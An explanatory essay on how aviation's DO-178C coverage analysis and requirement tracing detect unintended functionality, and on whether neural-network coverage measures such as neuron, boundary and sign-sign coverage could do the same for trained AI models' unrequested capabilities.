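# Structural coverage, unintended functionality and the unrequested capabilities of AI models

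## Background: requirements, traces and trained models

Structural coverage analysis is a check on aircraft software. Engineers run tests written from the software's requirements, record which parts of the program ran, and then explain every part that did not. They also keep a written link from each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. Together, the two practices reveal code that does something nobody asked for and whose effects in flight nobody has considered.

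A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also do many things that nobody specified in writing. But engineers train such a model instead of writing it from requirements, so it isn't obvious how the aviation practices could apply to it. We need to know what those practices depend on to see where they stop applying.

### The aviation standard

Both practices belong to DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. The industry bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, produce it jointly, and EUROCAE issues it as ED-12C. NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) note in *Explicate ’78* that the two versions have identical content under different numbers.

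Neither body makes law. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the airworthiness regulations, and following DO-178C is a recognised way to show that the software does so. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes this route as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". Applicants who choose it must follow it in every applicable respect. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) sets similar terms for Europe. An applicant there may propose another method, but must show that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and must get the agency's approval. A substitute for coverage analysis is therefore possible in principle, but it would have to serve the same purpose.

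The first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential. Revision A followed in 1985 with three numbered levels. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, came out in December 1992 and introduced the five levels, A to E, that are still in use. A joint committee began revising it in 2005 and finished DO-178C in November 2011. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a consultant's account of the changes, reports that the committee wanted to improve the text "without raising the bar", and most of the changes are clarifications. In DO-178B, the purpose of verification was to show that the finished program satisfies its requirements. DO-178C added the purpose of providing confidence that the program has no unintended functionality. The committee also wrote supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, but not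 for machine learning.

The level of a piece of software depends on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to. The higher the level, the more objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 69 |
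| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a significant rise in crew workload | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, well within the crew's ability to handle | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

A separate system safety assessment, not the software team, sets the level by working out what happens to the aircraft when each function fails. Holloway and Graydon point out that if the assessors assign level D to software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, critical errors are more likely to get in and go unnoticed, however faithfully the developers follow the standard.

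### Requirements at two levels

A requirement is a testable statement of what the software must do. Aviation developers work with two levels of requirements. George Romanski, head of the certification firm Verocel, explained the difference to Wong in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. High-level requirements describe the software's intended behaviour at its boundary with the rest of the system, and need not reflect how the program is built. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly.

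Suppose that software controls the heating in a microwave oven. A high-level requirement might be that heating stops within half a second of the door opening. A low-level requirement under it might be that the program reads the door switch on every cycle and turns off the heating relay if the switch is open.

Engineers also add requirements during design. For example, they may decide that the controller should restart whenever the program hangs. This is a derived requirement because it does not trace to any of the high-level requirements for cooking food. Pothon adds that, under DO-178C, a requirement that does trace to a higher-level one can still count as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond it.

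DO-178C allows derived requirements, but the developer must record why each one exists and pass it to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including the safety assessors. In the oven example, the assessors would want to know whether a restart halfway through cooking could leave the heating on. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) tells the agency's own engineers to look for evidence that this handover happened and that the system engineers responded.

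In a requirements-based test, both the inputs and the expected results come from a requirement rather than from the code. For the oven, the tester starts the heating, opens the door and expects the relay to be off within half a second. If the tester took the expected result from the code, the test would only check the code against itself and could miss a violation of the requirement.

### Traces in both directions

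A trace is a recorded link between two items, such as a requirement and the code that implements it, or a requirement and its test. DO-178C made trace data a separate item in a project's records, and the links must work in both directions. Projects can choose the format. NASA's software engineering handbook describes a simple matrix that engineers fill in from left to right as the project moves from requirements to design and later stages. They read a row rightward for the forward trace, and leftward from a design element for the backward trace to its parent requirement.

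For the oven, part of such a matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Heating stops when the door opens | Door routine | Door test |
| Child lock blocks the start button | none | none |
| none | Two-button routine | none |

A forward trace finds a requirement without code. In this example, somebody forgot to implement the child lock, so the oven will do less than its buyers expect. A backward trace finds code without a requirement, as in the bottom row. Perhaps a programmer needed a quick way to measure the current in the factory, so they wrote a routine that runs the heating with the door open while someone holds down Start and Clock, and the routine stayed in the product.

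The two-button routine is unintended functionality, which is anything the software does that no requirement, including a derived one, specifies. The oven would pass its door test, since the tester has no reason to press those two buttons at once. The restart function is different because somebody declared it and somebody else considered whether it was dangerous.

One weakness of traces is that people write them. If the programmer had put the two-button shortcut inside the door routine, the matrix would link that routine to a valid requirement, and the bottom row would not exist. This is one reason to also measure which code the tests exercise.

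### Why correct software counts as safe

DO-178C contains little explanation of why its objectives should lead to safe software. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, a NASA paper of 2012, began to reconstruct the missing argument, and found that it leans on an assumption which the standard implies but does not state. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The requirements include everything necessary for an adequate level of safety.
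2. The software meets its requirements.
3. Therefore the software provides an adequate level of safety.

DO-178C deals only with the second step. The system safety assessment handles the first and has its own guidance documents. Holloway therefore accepts the common remark that DO-178C is, strictly speaking, not a safety standard. He also stresses that correctness does not imply safety in general. It does in aviation because another process is supposed to have already supplied a complete set of safety requirements. Holloway and Graydon, who later worked out the whole argument, write that if that process fails, developers who follow the standard may correctly implement bad requirements.

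An unrequested function can undermine either step of this argument, so that the safety assessment doesn't describe the oven people actually use. If no requirement forbids heating with the door open, because the assessors considered only the door opening during normal cooking, then the first step is false. The requirements are incomplete, and software that meets all of them can still injure somebody. If the requirements do forbid it, then the second step is false, but the developers have no evidence of that because all their tests passed.

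A function that nobody requested may be harmless, such as a forgotten routine that blinks a light. But until someone finds and examines the routine, it is harmless only by luck.

Holloway and Graydon give two warnings about this arrangement. They doubt whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate processes as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely tied to the surrounding system. They also caution that DO-178C alone would work poorly in communities where software developers write their own requirements. Both warnings seem to apply well to AI companies. Such a company typically decides for itself how its model should behave, and no outside process gives it a complete list of safety requirements.

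### How a language model comes about

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. A computer produces an answer by repeatedly picking one of these pieces, adding it to the text and running the network again.

The network consists of many simple units called neurons. A neuron receives numbers, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

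a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which other neurons receive as one of their inputs. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, a constant of zero, and a function that replaces negative sums with zero. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give an activation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Inputs of 0.2 and 1 give 0.16 − 0.4 = −0.24, which the function replaces with zero. Activations change with each text the model processes, while the weights, a term that usually includes the constants, stay fixed after training. A large model has many billions of weights.

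The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them without anyone setting their values by hand. The program feeds in a passage from a huge collection of text and takes the probability p that the network gave to the piece that came next. The error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. For every weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more text until it has processed what may be trillions of pieces.

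Developers then train the model further on examples of tasks with good answers, adjusting the weights to make such answers more likely. They also have people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and reward the model for being right. All these stages can change the same weights.

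No one writes low-level requirements at any point in this process. In the first stage, the nearest thing to a specification is the instruction to reduce the prediction error, which applies to all the weights at once. A network that has learned some French or some programming is better at predicting the next word of a French sentence or the next line of a computer program, so training builds up such abilities without anyone having listed them. Many AI companies write documents about how their models should behave, but these affect the weights only through training examples and judgements. Each example or judgement may shift a great many weights slightly, and each weight ends up as the sum of many small shifts, so there is no sensible way to trace an individual weight to a particular sentence of the document.

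A language model runs on ordinary code, which engineers could trace in the usual way. But this code mostly multiplies and adds, and largely the same statements run whether the model is writing a recipe or a computer virus. The difference between the two lies in the numbers that the code multiplies and adds.

In aviation, DO-178C uses the term "parameter data items" for data that influence how a program behaves, such as a configuration file. According to the FAA guide, the high-level requirements should describe how the software uses such data, how the data are structured and, where applicable, what value each element has. A developer could easily describe the structure of a model's weights, but no one could write a requirement that fixes the value of a single weight except by copying it from the trained model. A requirement copied this way cannot justify the weight's value.

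So the backward trace has no requirement to lead to. An unrequested capability is a trained model's ability to perform a task that no stated requirement specifies, and nearly everything a general-purpose model can do fits this definition. Whether such capabilities are unintended is debatable, since the developers set out to build something general. But the developers still need to know what they have built, as the makers of the oven did. What could do for a trained model what coverage and traces do for code?

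## How DO-178C finds code that no requirement asked for

Engineers first check that every requirement has enough tests, then measure which code those tests exercised. They work in this order because the measurement means little unless the tests cover the requirements properly.

### From tests to a list of gaps

For example, a requirement might be that a cockpit warning horn must sound when the aircraft is low with its landing gear up. Testers derive ordinary tests from this requirement, such as a low approach with the gear up. They also derive robustness tests for abnormal conditions, such as an altitude reading that no real aircraft could produce.

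In requirements coverage analysis, a reviewer confirms that this set of tests covers each requirement under both ordinary and abnormal conditions. DO-178C requires this analysis for high-level requirements at levels A to D, and for low-level requirements at levels A to C.

Tests that pass this check can still miss part of the program. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the requirements may describe the program's behaviour incompletely or too coarsely. Programmers also make choices that the requirements leave open. To double a number y, a programmer could write 2 * y, y + y or y / 0.5, and a tester working from the requirement doesn't know which one the code uses. The tutorial dates from the time of DO-178B, but DO-178C kept the coverage criteria it explains.

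Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) draw the requirements and the program as two overlapping shapes in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA. The overlap contains functions that were both requested and built, correctly or incorrectly. One side contains requested functions that nobody built, and the other contains functions that the program has but nobody specified. They say that requirements coverage "generally" finds the missing functions but not the unspecified ones, and that structural coverage "generally" does the reverse.

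To measure structural coverage, engineers usually use a tool to insert probes into the program. The tool runs the requirements-based tests and records which probes are triggered. Because the probes change the program, the engineers also run the same tests on the original version and compare the results. The probe records give them a list of the parts of the program that the tests did not exercise sufficiently.

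### Statements, decisions and conditions

How much is sufficient depends on the software level. DO-178C has three criteria for the logic of a program, each stricter than the last:

| Criterion | Levels | What the requirements-based tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | Run every statement at least once |
| Decision coverage | A, B | Make every decision come out both true and false, and use every entry and exit point of the program |
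| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | A | In addition, give every condition both values and show that it can change the outcome of its decision on its own |

A condition is a single item that is either true or false, such as "the gear is up". A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, which may join several conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Level D software needs no structural coverage. At levels A to C, the tests must also exercise the ways the program's components pass data and control to each other.

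*Structural Coverage Analysis of Entry and Exit Points* (Kozyrev, 2022) notes that DO-178C doesn't define entry points, exit points or their coverage, so the makers of coverage tools have to supply their own definitions.

The most thorough way to test a decision is to try every combination of its condition values. With n independent conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional condition doubles the number of tests. MC/DC requires far fewer. In its original form, each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. One test can belong to several pairs.

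These pairs require at least n + 1 tests. If each test is a dot and each condition is a line joining the two tests in its pair, then following a line changes only that condition. The lines cannot form a closed loop, because going around it would change a condition and never change it back. Without a loop, n lines need at least n + 1 dots.

For a decision with 36 conditions, that is 37 tests instead of 68,719,476,736. Hayhurst and colleagues calculate that, at 100 tests a second, the full set would take about 22 years and the 37 would take less than half a second. Such decisions are rare. The tutorial gives counts for the level A software in five pieces of airliner equipment from 1995. Of some 20,000 logical expressions, about four in five had just one condition, but two had 36 or more.

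Holloway reports that the committee behind DO-178B wanted level A developers to explore their logic fully, but recognised that testing every combination was impractical. As a compromise, it chose MC/DC, a method that three aircraft programmes had adapted from hardware circuit testing. The official rationale for the weaker criteria is little more than the committee's judgement that they were good enough for their levels.

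The original form also had trouble with conditions that appear twice in a decision. In (A and B) or (A and C), changing one A also changes the other. DO-178C therefore officially allows masking, in which other conditions may change between the two tests of a pair if the logic of the decision prevents them from affecting the outcome. With masking, a few decisions need slightly fewer than n + 1 tests.

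### A horn with an extra condition

Suppose that the programmer of the cockpit horn writes this line:

horn := (low and gear_up) or service

The testers haven't seen it. They work from the requirement, which covers only height and landing gear, and run three tests with the service input off, its normal position.

| Test | low | gear_up | service | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
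| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| FTF | false | true | false | silent |

All three tests pass. The line runs in each test, so statement coverage is complete after one. The decision is true in TTF and false in TFF, so those two tests complete decision coverage. At level B, coverage analysis would end here, and no one would have noticed the word "service".

For MC/DC, the engineers need a pair of tests for each condition. TTF and FTF differ only in "low", and the horn sounds in one and stays silent in the other. TTF and TFF do the same for "gear_up". But "service" has no pair, because it was false in every test. Three conditions need at least four tests, so no set of three tests would have been enough.

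A fourth test, TFT, would close the gap. In this test, the aircraft is low, the gear is down and the service input is on. The tester needs to know what the horn should do, but no requirement mentions a service input. If the tester reads the requirement as implying silence whenever the gear is down, the test fails, because the horn sounds. If the tester thinks the requirement leaves the case open, there is no expected result to check the horn against. In both cases, somebody has to ask the programmer what "service" is for.

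MC/DC requires evidence that each condition affects the result, so checking that every condition has been both true and false is not enough. Suppose the testers had left the service input on during one low approach with the gear up. "Service" would then have taken both values, and the test would have passed. But the horn would have sounded anyway, so the test would have revealed nothing about the effect of "service", and MC/DC analysis would still have shown a coverage gap.

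The backward trace might well have missed this function, just as it would miss a shortcut inside the oven's door routine. MC/DC checks the code in finer detail, down to a single word in the line.

### What a gap can turn out to be

Coverage analysis shows that "service" never affected the outcome in the tests, but not why it is in the code. DO-178C gives four possible explanations for such a gap, and what the developer must do depends on which one applies.

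**A test may be missing.** Perhaps the horn is required to sound when a mechanic switches on the service input, but the testers overlooked that requirement or tested it poorly. The developer then adds a test based on the requirement and runs it. Requirements coverage analysis should catch a requirement with no tests, but a requirement can have some tests and still need more.

**A missing requirement.** The programmer may have had a good reason for the service input that nobody wrote down. The developer has to add the missing requirement and then write tests from it. If it is a derived requirement, the developer also sends it to the safety assessors with the reason for it. They may want to know what happens if the switch sticks and the horn sounds throughout a landing.

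If "service" is left over from an older product and nobody can justify it, it is **extraneous code**, and the developer has to remove it. DO-178B had only the term "dead code", meaning code that cannot run or data that the program cannot use. "Service" wouldn't qualify, because the horn sounds when the input is on. Pothon explains that DO-178C introduced "extraneous code" as a wider term for any code that results from an error, whether or not it can run. A developer may keep such code in the source files only after showing that it is absent from the program on the aircraft and putting procedures in place to keep it out of later releases.

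**Deactivated code.** "Service" may trace to a requirement for another version of the aircraft, one with a ground-test panel. The developer can keep the code, but must show that nothing can switch it on by accident in an aircraft without the panel. For the version with the panel, the developer must test the function like any other.

The gap looks identical in all four cases, so an engineer has to go back to the requirements, and often to the programmer, to find out which case it is. By itself, coverage analysis only shows where to look for unintended functionality, and there have to be few enough gaps for someone to examine each one.

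If extraneous code happens to run during the tests, it leaves no gap in coverage, and only the backward trace or a careful reading of the code can find it.

### Why tests written from the code do not count

A tester could easily close the gap in the horn example by reading the line of code, seeing that the horn should sound when "service" is true, and writing test TFT with that as the expected result. The test would pass and complete MC/DC, but nobody would have asked why the service input exists.

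Under DO-178C, tests count towards structural coverage only if they come from requirements, and Pothon notes that the revision added a paragraph to make this explicit. DO-178A had called for tests based on the structure of the code, without specifying what kind or how many, and DO-178B dropped them. Some confusion remained after that change. MC/DC measures how thorough the requirements-based tests were, and Holloway writes that people who speak of doing "MC/DC testing" are either using the language very loosely or don't know what they are talking about.

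FAQ #44 in DO-248, a companion volume that explains DO-178, gives further reasons for the rule. A tester who starts from the code will never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot, since there is no code to prompt a test. Such a tester also tends to treat whatever the program does as the correct result.

Hayhurst and colleagues give an example of how this can hide an ordinary mistake. The requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types B instead of A, which gives B and (B xor C). Four requirements-based tests, which reviewers had accepted as adequate, all pass. But coverage analysis shows a gap, because no test makes the "xor" part matter while B is false. The engineer then derives another test from the requirement, with A true, B false and C true. According to the requirement, the result should be true, but the program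 returns false. A tester who had taken the expected result from the code would have written "false" and seen the test pass.

A set of requirements-based tests can satisfy MC/DC and still miss a fault. For "A or B", the smallest set that satisfies MC/DC tests three cases, where both conditions are false, only A is true, and only B is true. A program with "xor" in place of "or" would give the same three results, because the two differ only when both conditions are true, and MC/DC doesn't require that test.

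### Code that the compiler adds

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the processor runs. Some of these instructions may have no counterpart in the source, such as a check the compiler adds to make sure a position lies within a table before the program reads from it. Hayhurst and colleagues cite the software testing author Boris Beizer's estimate that, for good logic-heavy code, tests that run every source statement might run 75% or less of the object code.

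No requirement covers the added instructions and no programmer wrote them, so at level A the developer must find any object code that doesn't trace directly to the source and verify that it is correct. This check applies only to the untraceable code. Hayhurst and colleagues say it is a common misconception that the whole MC/DC analysis must be repeated on the object code.

Pothon reports that developers often misunderstood this duty under DO-178B, where it appeared in the text but not in the table of objectives. DO-178C makes it a separate objective and extends it beyond compilers to linkers and any other tools that help produce the final program. According to a note, direct traceability has to account for branches and side effects.

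Engineers can automate much of the comparison. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, by Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska, describes a traceability analyser that they developed for an Airbus control system. The certification authorities accepted the workflow that uses it for level A.

Chilenski and Kurtz examined whether measuring coverage on the final program would make the source code irrelevant. They listed all 32 ways in which a function could be present in or absent from the high-level requirements, the design, the source code, the object code and the final program. Coverage of the source would do better in a few cases, and coverage of the object code or the final program in a few others, but in most cases the choice made no difference. They concluded that the three kinds of coverage are equivalent in theory because each is incomplete.

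### The argument behind the procedure

FAQ #43 in DO-248, which dates from the DO-178B era and remains in the current edition, explains most fully why all this should give confidence that a program has no unintended functionality. When the committee drafted DO-178B, it realised that requirements-based tests could show that the intended functions worked, but could not fully show that the program had no other functions. It chose structural coverage analysis as a technically feasible way to fill that gap.

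The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Requirements-based tests show that the program performs its intended functions properly.
2. Code without a link to any requirement may remain unexercised by these tests.
3. Structural coverage analysis reveals the unexercised code, and the developer resolves every gap.
4. All the remaining code is therefore reachable and adequately tested.
5. This gives "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions".

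Holloway lists the claims that an argument for DO-178C would have to support, and one of them is that structural coverage analysis identifies the unintended functions in the software. The FAQ supports a weaker claim, because code not linked to a requirement only "may" escape the tests.

Even the modest conclusion needs three premises. First, a function must be in a piece of code that somebody can locate. Otherwise, an unwanted function could exist without leaving any piece of code unexercised. Second, each legitimate piece must trace to a requirement, so that an engineer can tell it from an illegitimate one. Third, exercising a piece must include comparing its behaviour with that requirement. A note to FAQ #43 says explicitly that running the code isn't enough.

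The horn satisfies all three. The unwanted function sits in the word "service", an engineer can look for a requirement behind that word, and the fourth test would compare its effect with that requirement. (DO-178C's formal methods supplement also opens a route through mathematical proof.)

But the match between functions and pieces of code depends on how the programmer wrote the program. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a program that must report whether a stop light is red. One programmer reads the red lamp directly. Another writes "not green and not yellow". The tutorial treats the two versions as equivalent, which they are as long as exactly one lamp is lit. If all three lamps are off, however, the second version reports red. Three ordinary tests, one for each colour, give that version full MC/DC. No separate piece of code produces the false report, so a coverage tool has nothing to flag.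 A robustness test with all the lamps off would reveal it, but only if somebody thought to include that test.

### The same horn as a table

Programmers often replace logic with a table of stored answers. For the horn, let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, and let the program be:

x := 4 * low + 2 * gear_up + service

horn := table[x]

The first line turns the three inputs into a number from 0 to 7. The second looks up the answer at that position, where 1 means the horn sounds.

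| x | low | gear_up | service | table[x] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This program behaves exactly like the original, including the unrequested service function, but a single test, TTF, now runs both lines. The program has no decisions and no "and" or "or", so the stricter criteria measure nothing more. The coverage report shows 100%, even though none of the three tests reads positions 1, 3 or 5, which contain the service function.

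The same holds for any line of the form y := table[x]. One test covers the line fully, whatever the table's size or contents. The table's contents define the function, but a coverage tool doesn't count them. The line traces to a legitimate requirement, but it would trace to the same requirement if the table held something else. Each test checks the program against the requirement only at the table entry it reads.

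Developers should not assume they can escape MC/DC by moving their logic into tables. Hayhurst and colleagues consider a similar manoeuvre, packing many true-or-false values into one number and calling the operations on it arithmetic, and reject it because it would defeat the purpose of the objective. Some tables are legitimate and unavoidable, though, so aviation needs another way to check their contents.

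### How aviation checks data

DO-178C addresses this with its guidance on parameter data items, which are the closest thing in the standard to a file of weights. The developer checks the data itself rather than which lines of code ran.

The guidance adds two objectives. The first is to verify that the data file is correct and complete. According to Pothon, this means that the file has the structure and attributes specified in its high-level requirements, contains no unintended element, and has correct, consistent values within the permitted range. The second is to confirm that this verification was complete.

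This check would catch the unrequested values in the horn table. A reviewer would go through the eight entries and ask which requirement calls for each value. Positions 6 and 7 hold a 1 because the aircraft is low with its gear up in both cases, but no requirement calls for the 1s at positions 1, 3 and 5.

Developers may also verify a data file separately from the program that uses it if they show, among other things, that the program correctly handles any values within the limits in the requirements and can handle a file whose structure or attributes are invalid. They can then change the data without retesting the program.

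*FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), from the RTCA and EUROCAE user group Forum for Aeronautical Software, describes such a file in a jet engine's control computer. The software is level A, and errors in the pressure sensor can make the engine flame out. The manufacturer loads a table of temperatures and pressures during production to correct each sensor's readings. There could be hundreds or thousands of different tables, so nobody can prepare them all before certification. The software requirements fix the size of the table and the range of its values, and the developers verify the program with one or more sample files. The manufacturer checks the actual values in each unit's acceptance test.

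Checking only that values are within range would not be enough. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives another example, a file that adjusts the flight controls to the individual aircraft. The program usually checks this data for validity, but an incorrect value within the valid range could still affect safety, so somebody has to know the correct value.

Each entry in the engine table is a correction for a particular temperature and pressure, and the manufacturer finds the right value by calibrating the sensor. No such procedure exists for the weights of a language model. A reviewer could confirm their number, arrangement and range, and so establish that the file has no unintended elements in the sense of extra numbers. These checks would not show whether the model can write a computer virus.

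Aviation has an alternative to checking the values. If a tool fills in the data file and nobody verifies the result against the two objectives, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy. For a model's weights, that tool is the training program. Engineers could perhaps show that it calculates every adjustment correctly, which would establish that training had reduced the prediction error as intended. But the same correct adjustments also produce the unrequested capabilities.

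Counting which entries in the file had been read during the tests would not help either. For the horn table, that count would at least show that positions 1, 3 and 5 had not been read. But in a network that uses all its weights for every input, processing a single prompt reads the entire file, so the count would show no unread entries after one test.

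## The view that a neural network has parts that tests can cover

The coverage tool missed the unrequested function in the horn table because it counted lines of code instead of table entries. A better coverage unit (the item a coverage measure counts) would have made the method work again.

Some researchers hope to fix coverage for neural networks in the same way. Weights are no better than lines of code as a unit of coverage, but neurons, layers and patterns of activation behave differently from one input to the next. A useful unit must stay idle during some tests, or coverage would never show a gap. It must also correspond to something the network does, so that a gap indicates an untested function.

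### Neurons in place of statements

Researchers tried single neurons first. *DeepXplore* (2017) likens a neuron to a statement in a program. Each takes in what earlier ones produced and passes on a result, and a neuron with an activation of zero has no influence on later ones. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

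Early results looked promising. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in each of 15 networks, but covered less than 34% of the neurons. A neuron counted as covered if its activation exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different kinds of input also tended to activate different neurons. In a network of 268 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, about 84 were active for any one image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

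*DeepXplore* also describes a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary photographs rarely contain a red nose, so testers might never discover that the network mistakes a clown for a car. Neuron coverage wouldn't reveal this gap either, because a photograph of a face covers the nose neuron and a photograph of a red car covers the red neuron, so tests can cover both without including a clown.

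The result also depends heavily on the threshold. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard 10,000 test images achieved 100% coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, with a threshold of zero, but 24% with a threshold of 0.75. No requirement specifies which threshold to use. Zero is the closest analogue to statement coverage, but it makes high coverage very easy to reach. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding that 25 random images cover nearly all the neurons of a digit-recognition network.

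### An example with two neurons

Suppose that a tiny network sets the speed of a fan, y, from a sensor reading, x. The requirement is that y must always lie between 0, which is off, and 1, which is full speed. The network has two neurons, h1 and h2:

h1 = relu(x)

h2 = relu(x − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

Here "relu" is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| x | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
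| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | −8 |

With a threshold of zero, the input 1.5 activates both neurons, so this one test gives 100% neuron coverage, and its output of 0.5 is acceptable. The input 10 activates the same two neurons but gives −8, which is not a possible fan speed. A coverage tool would show no difference between the two tests. Unlike a program statement, which either runs or doesn't, a neuron can be active to different degrees, and its effect depends on how strongly it is active.

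Counting combinations of neurons would not solve this. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares the paths through a program to a network's activation patterns, each of which records which neurons are active. The fan network has three patterns: neither neuron is active, only h1 is, or both are. The inputs −1, 0.5 and 1.5 cover all three and every output is acceptable, so tests can cover every pattern and still miss the −8. A network with n such neurons could have up to 2ⁿ patterns, too many for anyone to cover in a network of realistic size.

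### How strongly a neuron is active

*DeepGauge* (2018) therefore takes the strength of activation into account. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. Several measures then use this range, or compare neurons within a layer:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each neuron's range into k equal sections. (Sections reached by the tests, over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons) |
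| Neuron boundary coverage | (Neurons that went above their range + neurons that went below it) / (2 × number of neurons) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | (Neurons that went above their range) / (number of neurons) |
| Top-k neuron coverage | (Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer in at least one test) / (number of neurons) |

*DeepGauge* also counts top-k patterns, the different combinations of most active neurons that appear during the tests.

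Suppose the fan's training data ran from 0 to 2. The output is acceptable throughout this interval. The range of h1 is 0 to 2 and the range of h2 is 0 to 1. With k = 2, the inputs 0.5 and 1.8 reach both halves of both ranges, so multisection coverage is 100%. But neither input takes a neuron outside its range, so boundary coverage is zero.

To raise the boundary coverage, the tester has to try an input above 2, and every such input gives a negative speed. This is how coverage analysis is supposed to work. The tool reports a gap, the tester writes another test with its expected result taken from the requirement, and the test fails. Boundary coverage still can't exceed 50%, because relu never returns a negative number and so neither neuron can go below its range. Somebody would have to explain the uncovered half, as they would for code that cannot run.

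In a real network there may be too many such gaps to explain. Usman and colleagues found that the standard test images reached only 0.87% of the boundary regions in LeNet-1, and 5.55% in a larger image network, ResNet20. They attribute such low figures to test images that closely resemble the training images. An engineer who investigated every gap would have to look at nearly every neuron. For each gap, they would learn only that no test had made the neuron unusually active, and it's hard to see which requirement they should consult to explain it.

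### Pairs of neurons in place of conditions

MC/DC caught the word "service" because it checks whether each condition can change a decision on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this idea by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions.

A neuron's sign is negative if the sum it computes before applying relu is below zero, and positive otherwise. Let i be a neuron in one layer and j a neuron in the next. Two test inputs, x₁ and x₂, give sign-sign coverage of the pair (i, j) if:

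1. sign(i, x₁) ≠ sign(i, x₂)
2. sign(h, x₁) = sign(h, x₂) for every other neuron h in the same layer as i
3. sign(j, x₁) ≠ sign(j, x₂)

The coverage of a test set is the number of covered pairs divided by the number of all pairs.

In the other three variants, a large change in a neuron's value can take the place of a change in sign:

| Variant | Neuron i | Other neurons in i's layer | Neuron j |
|---|---|---|---|
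| Sign-sign | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | keeps its sign, value changes | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keep their signs | keeps its sign, value changes |
| Value-value | keeps its sign, value changes | keep their signs | keeps its sign, value changes |

The tester decides how large a change in value must be. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the value of j to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They acknowledge that these choices were experimental.

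Sign-sign coverage does well on the fan if we count the output y as a neuron in the next layer. To cover the pair (h2, y), one input must lie between 0 and 1 and the other must be above 2. So any tests that cover this pair include one with a negative speed. (No two inputs can cover the other pair, h1 and y.)

It is also much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. The standard images that covered every neuron in LeNet-1 at a threshold of zero achieved only 5.8% sign-sign coverage, even though Usman and colleagues counted groups of neurons to keep the number of pairs manageable. Sun and colleagues used an optimisation program to construct inputs for ten small digit-recognition networks and reached 87% to 100% coverage. Between 6% and 19% of their test pairs were adversarial examples, nearly identical images that the network classified as different digits.

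The ten networks had fewer than 100 neurons in each hidden layer. In a large language model, 50,000 neurons in one layer might feed into 12,000 in the next. Those two layers alone would have 50,000 × 12,000 = 600 million pairs, and a tester who covered one pair a second would need 19 years. Two inputs can cover several pairs at once, but only pairs that share the same i, so by the same argument as for MC/DC, complete coverage needs at least 50,001 inputs.

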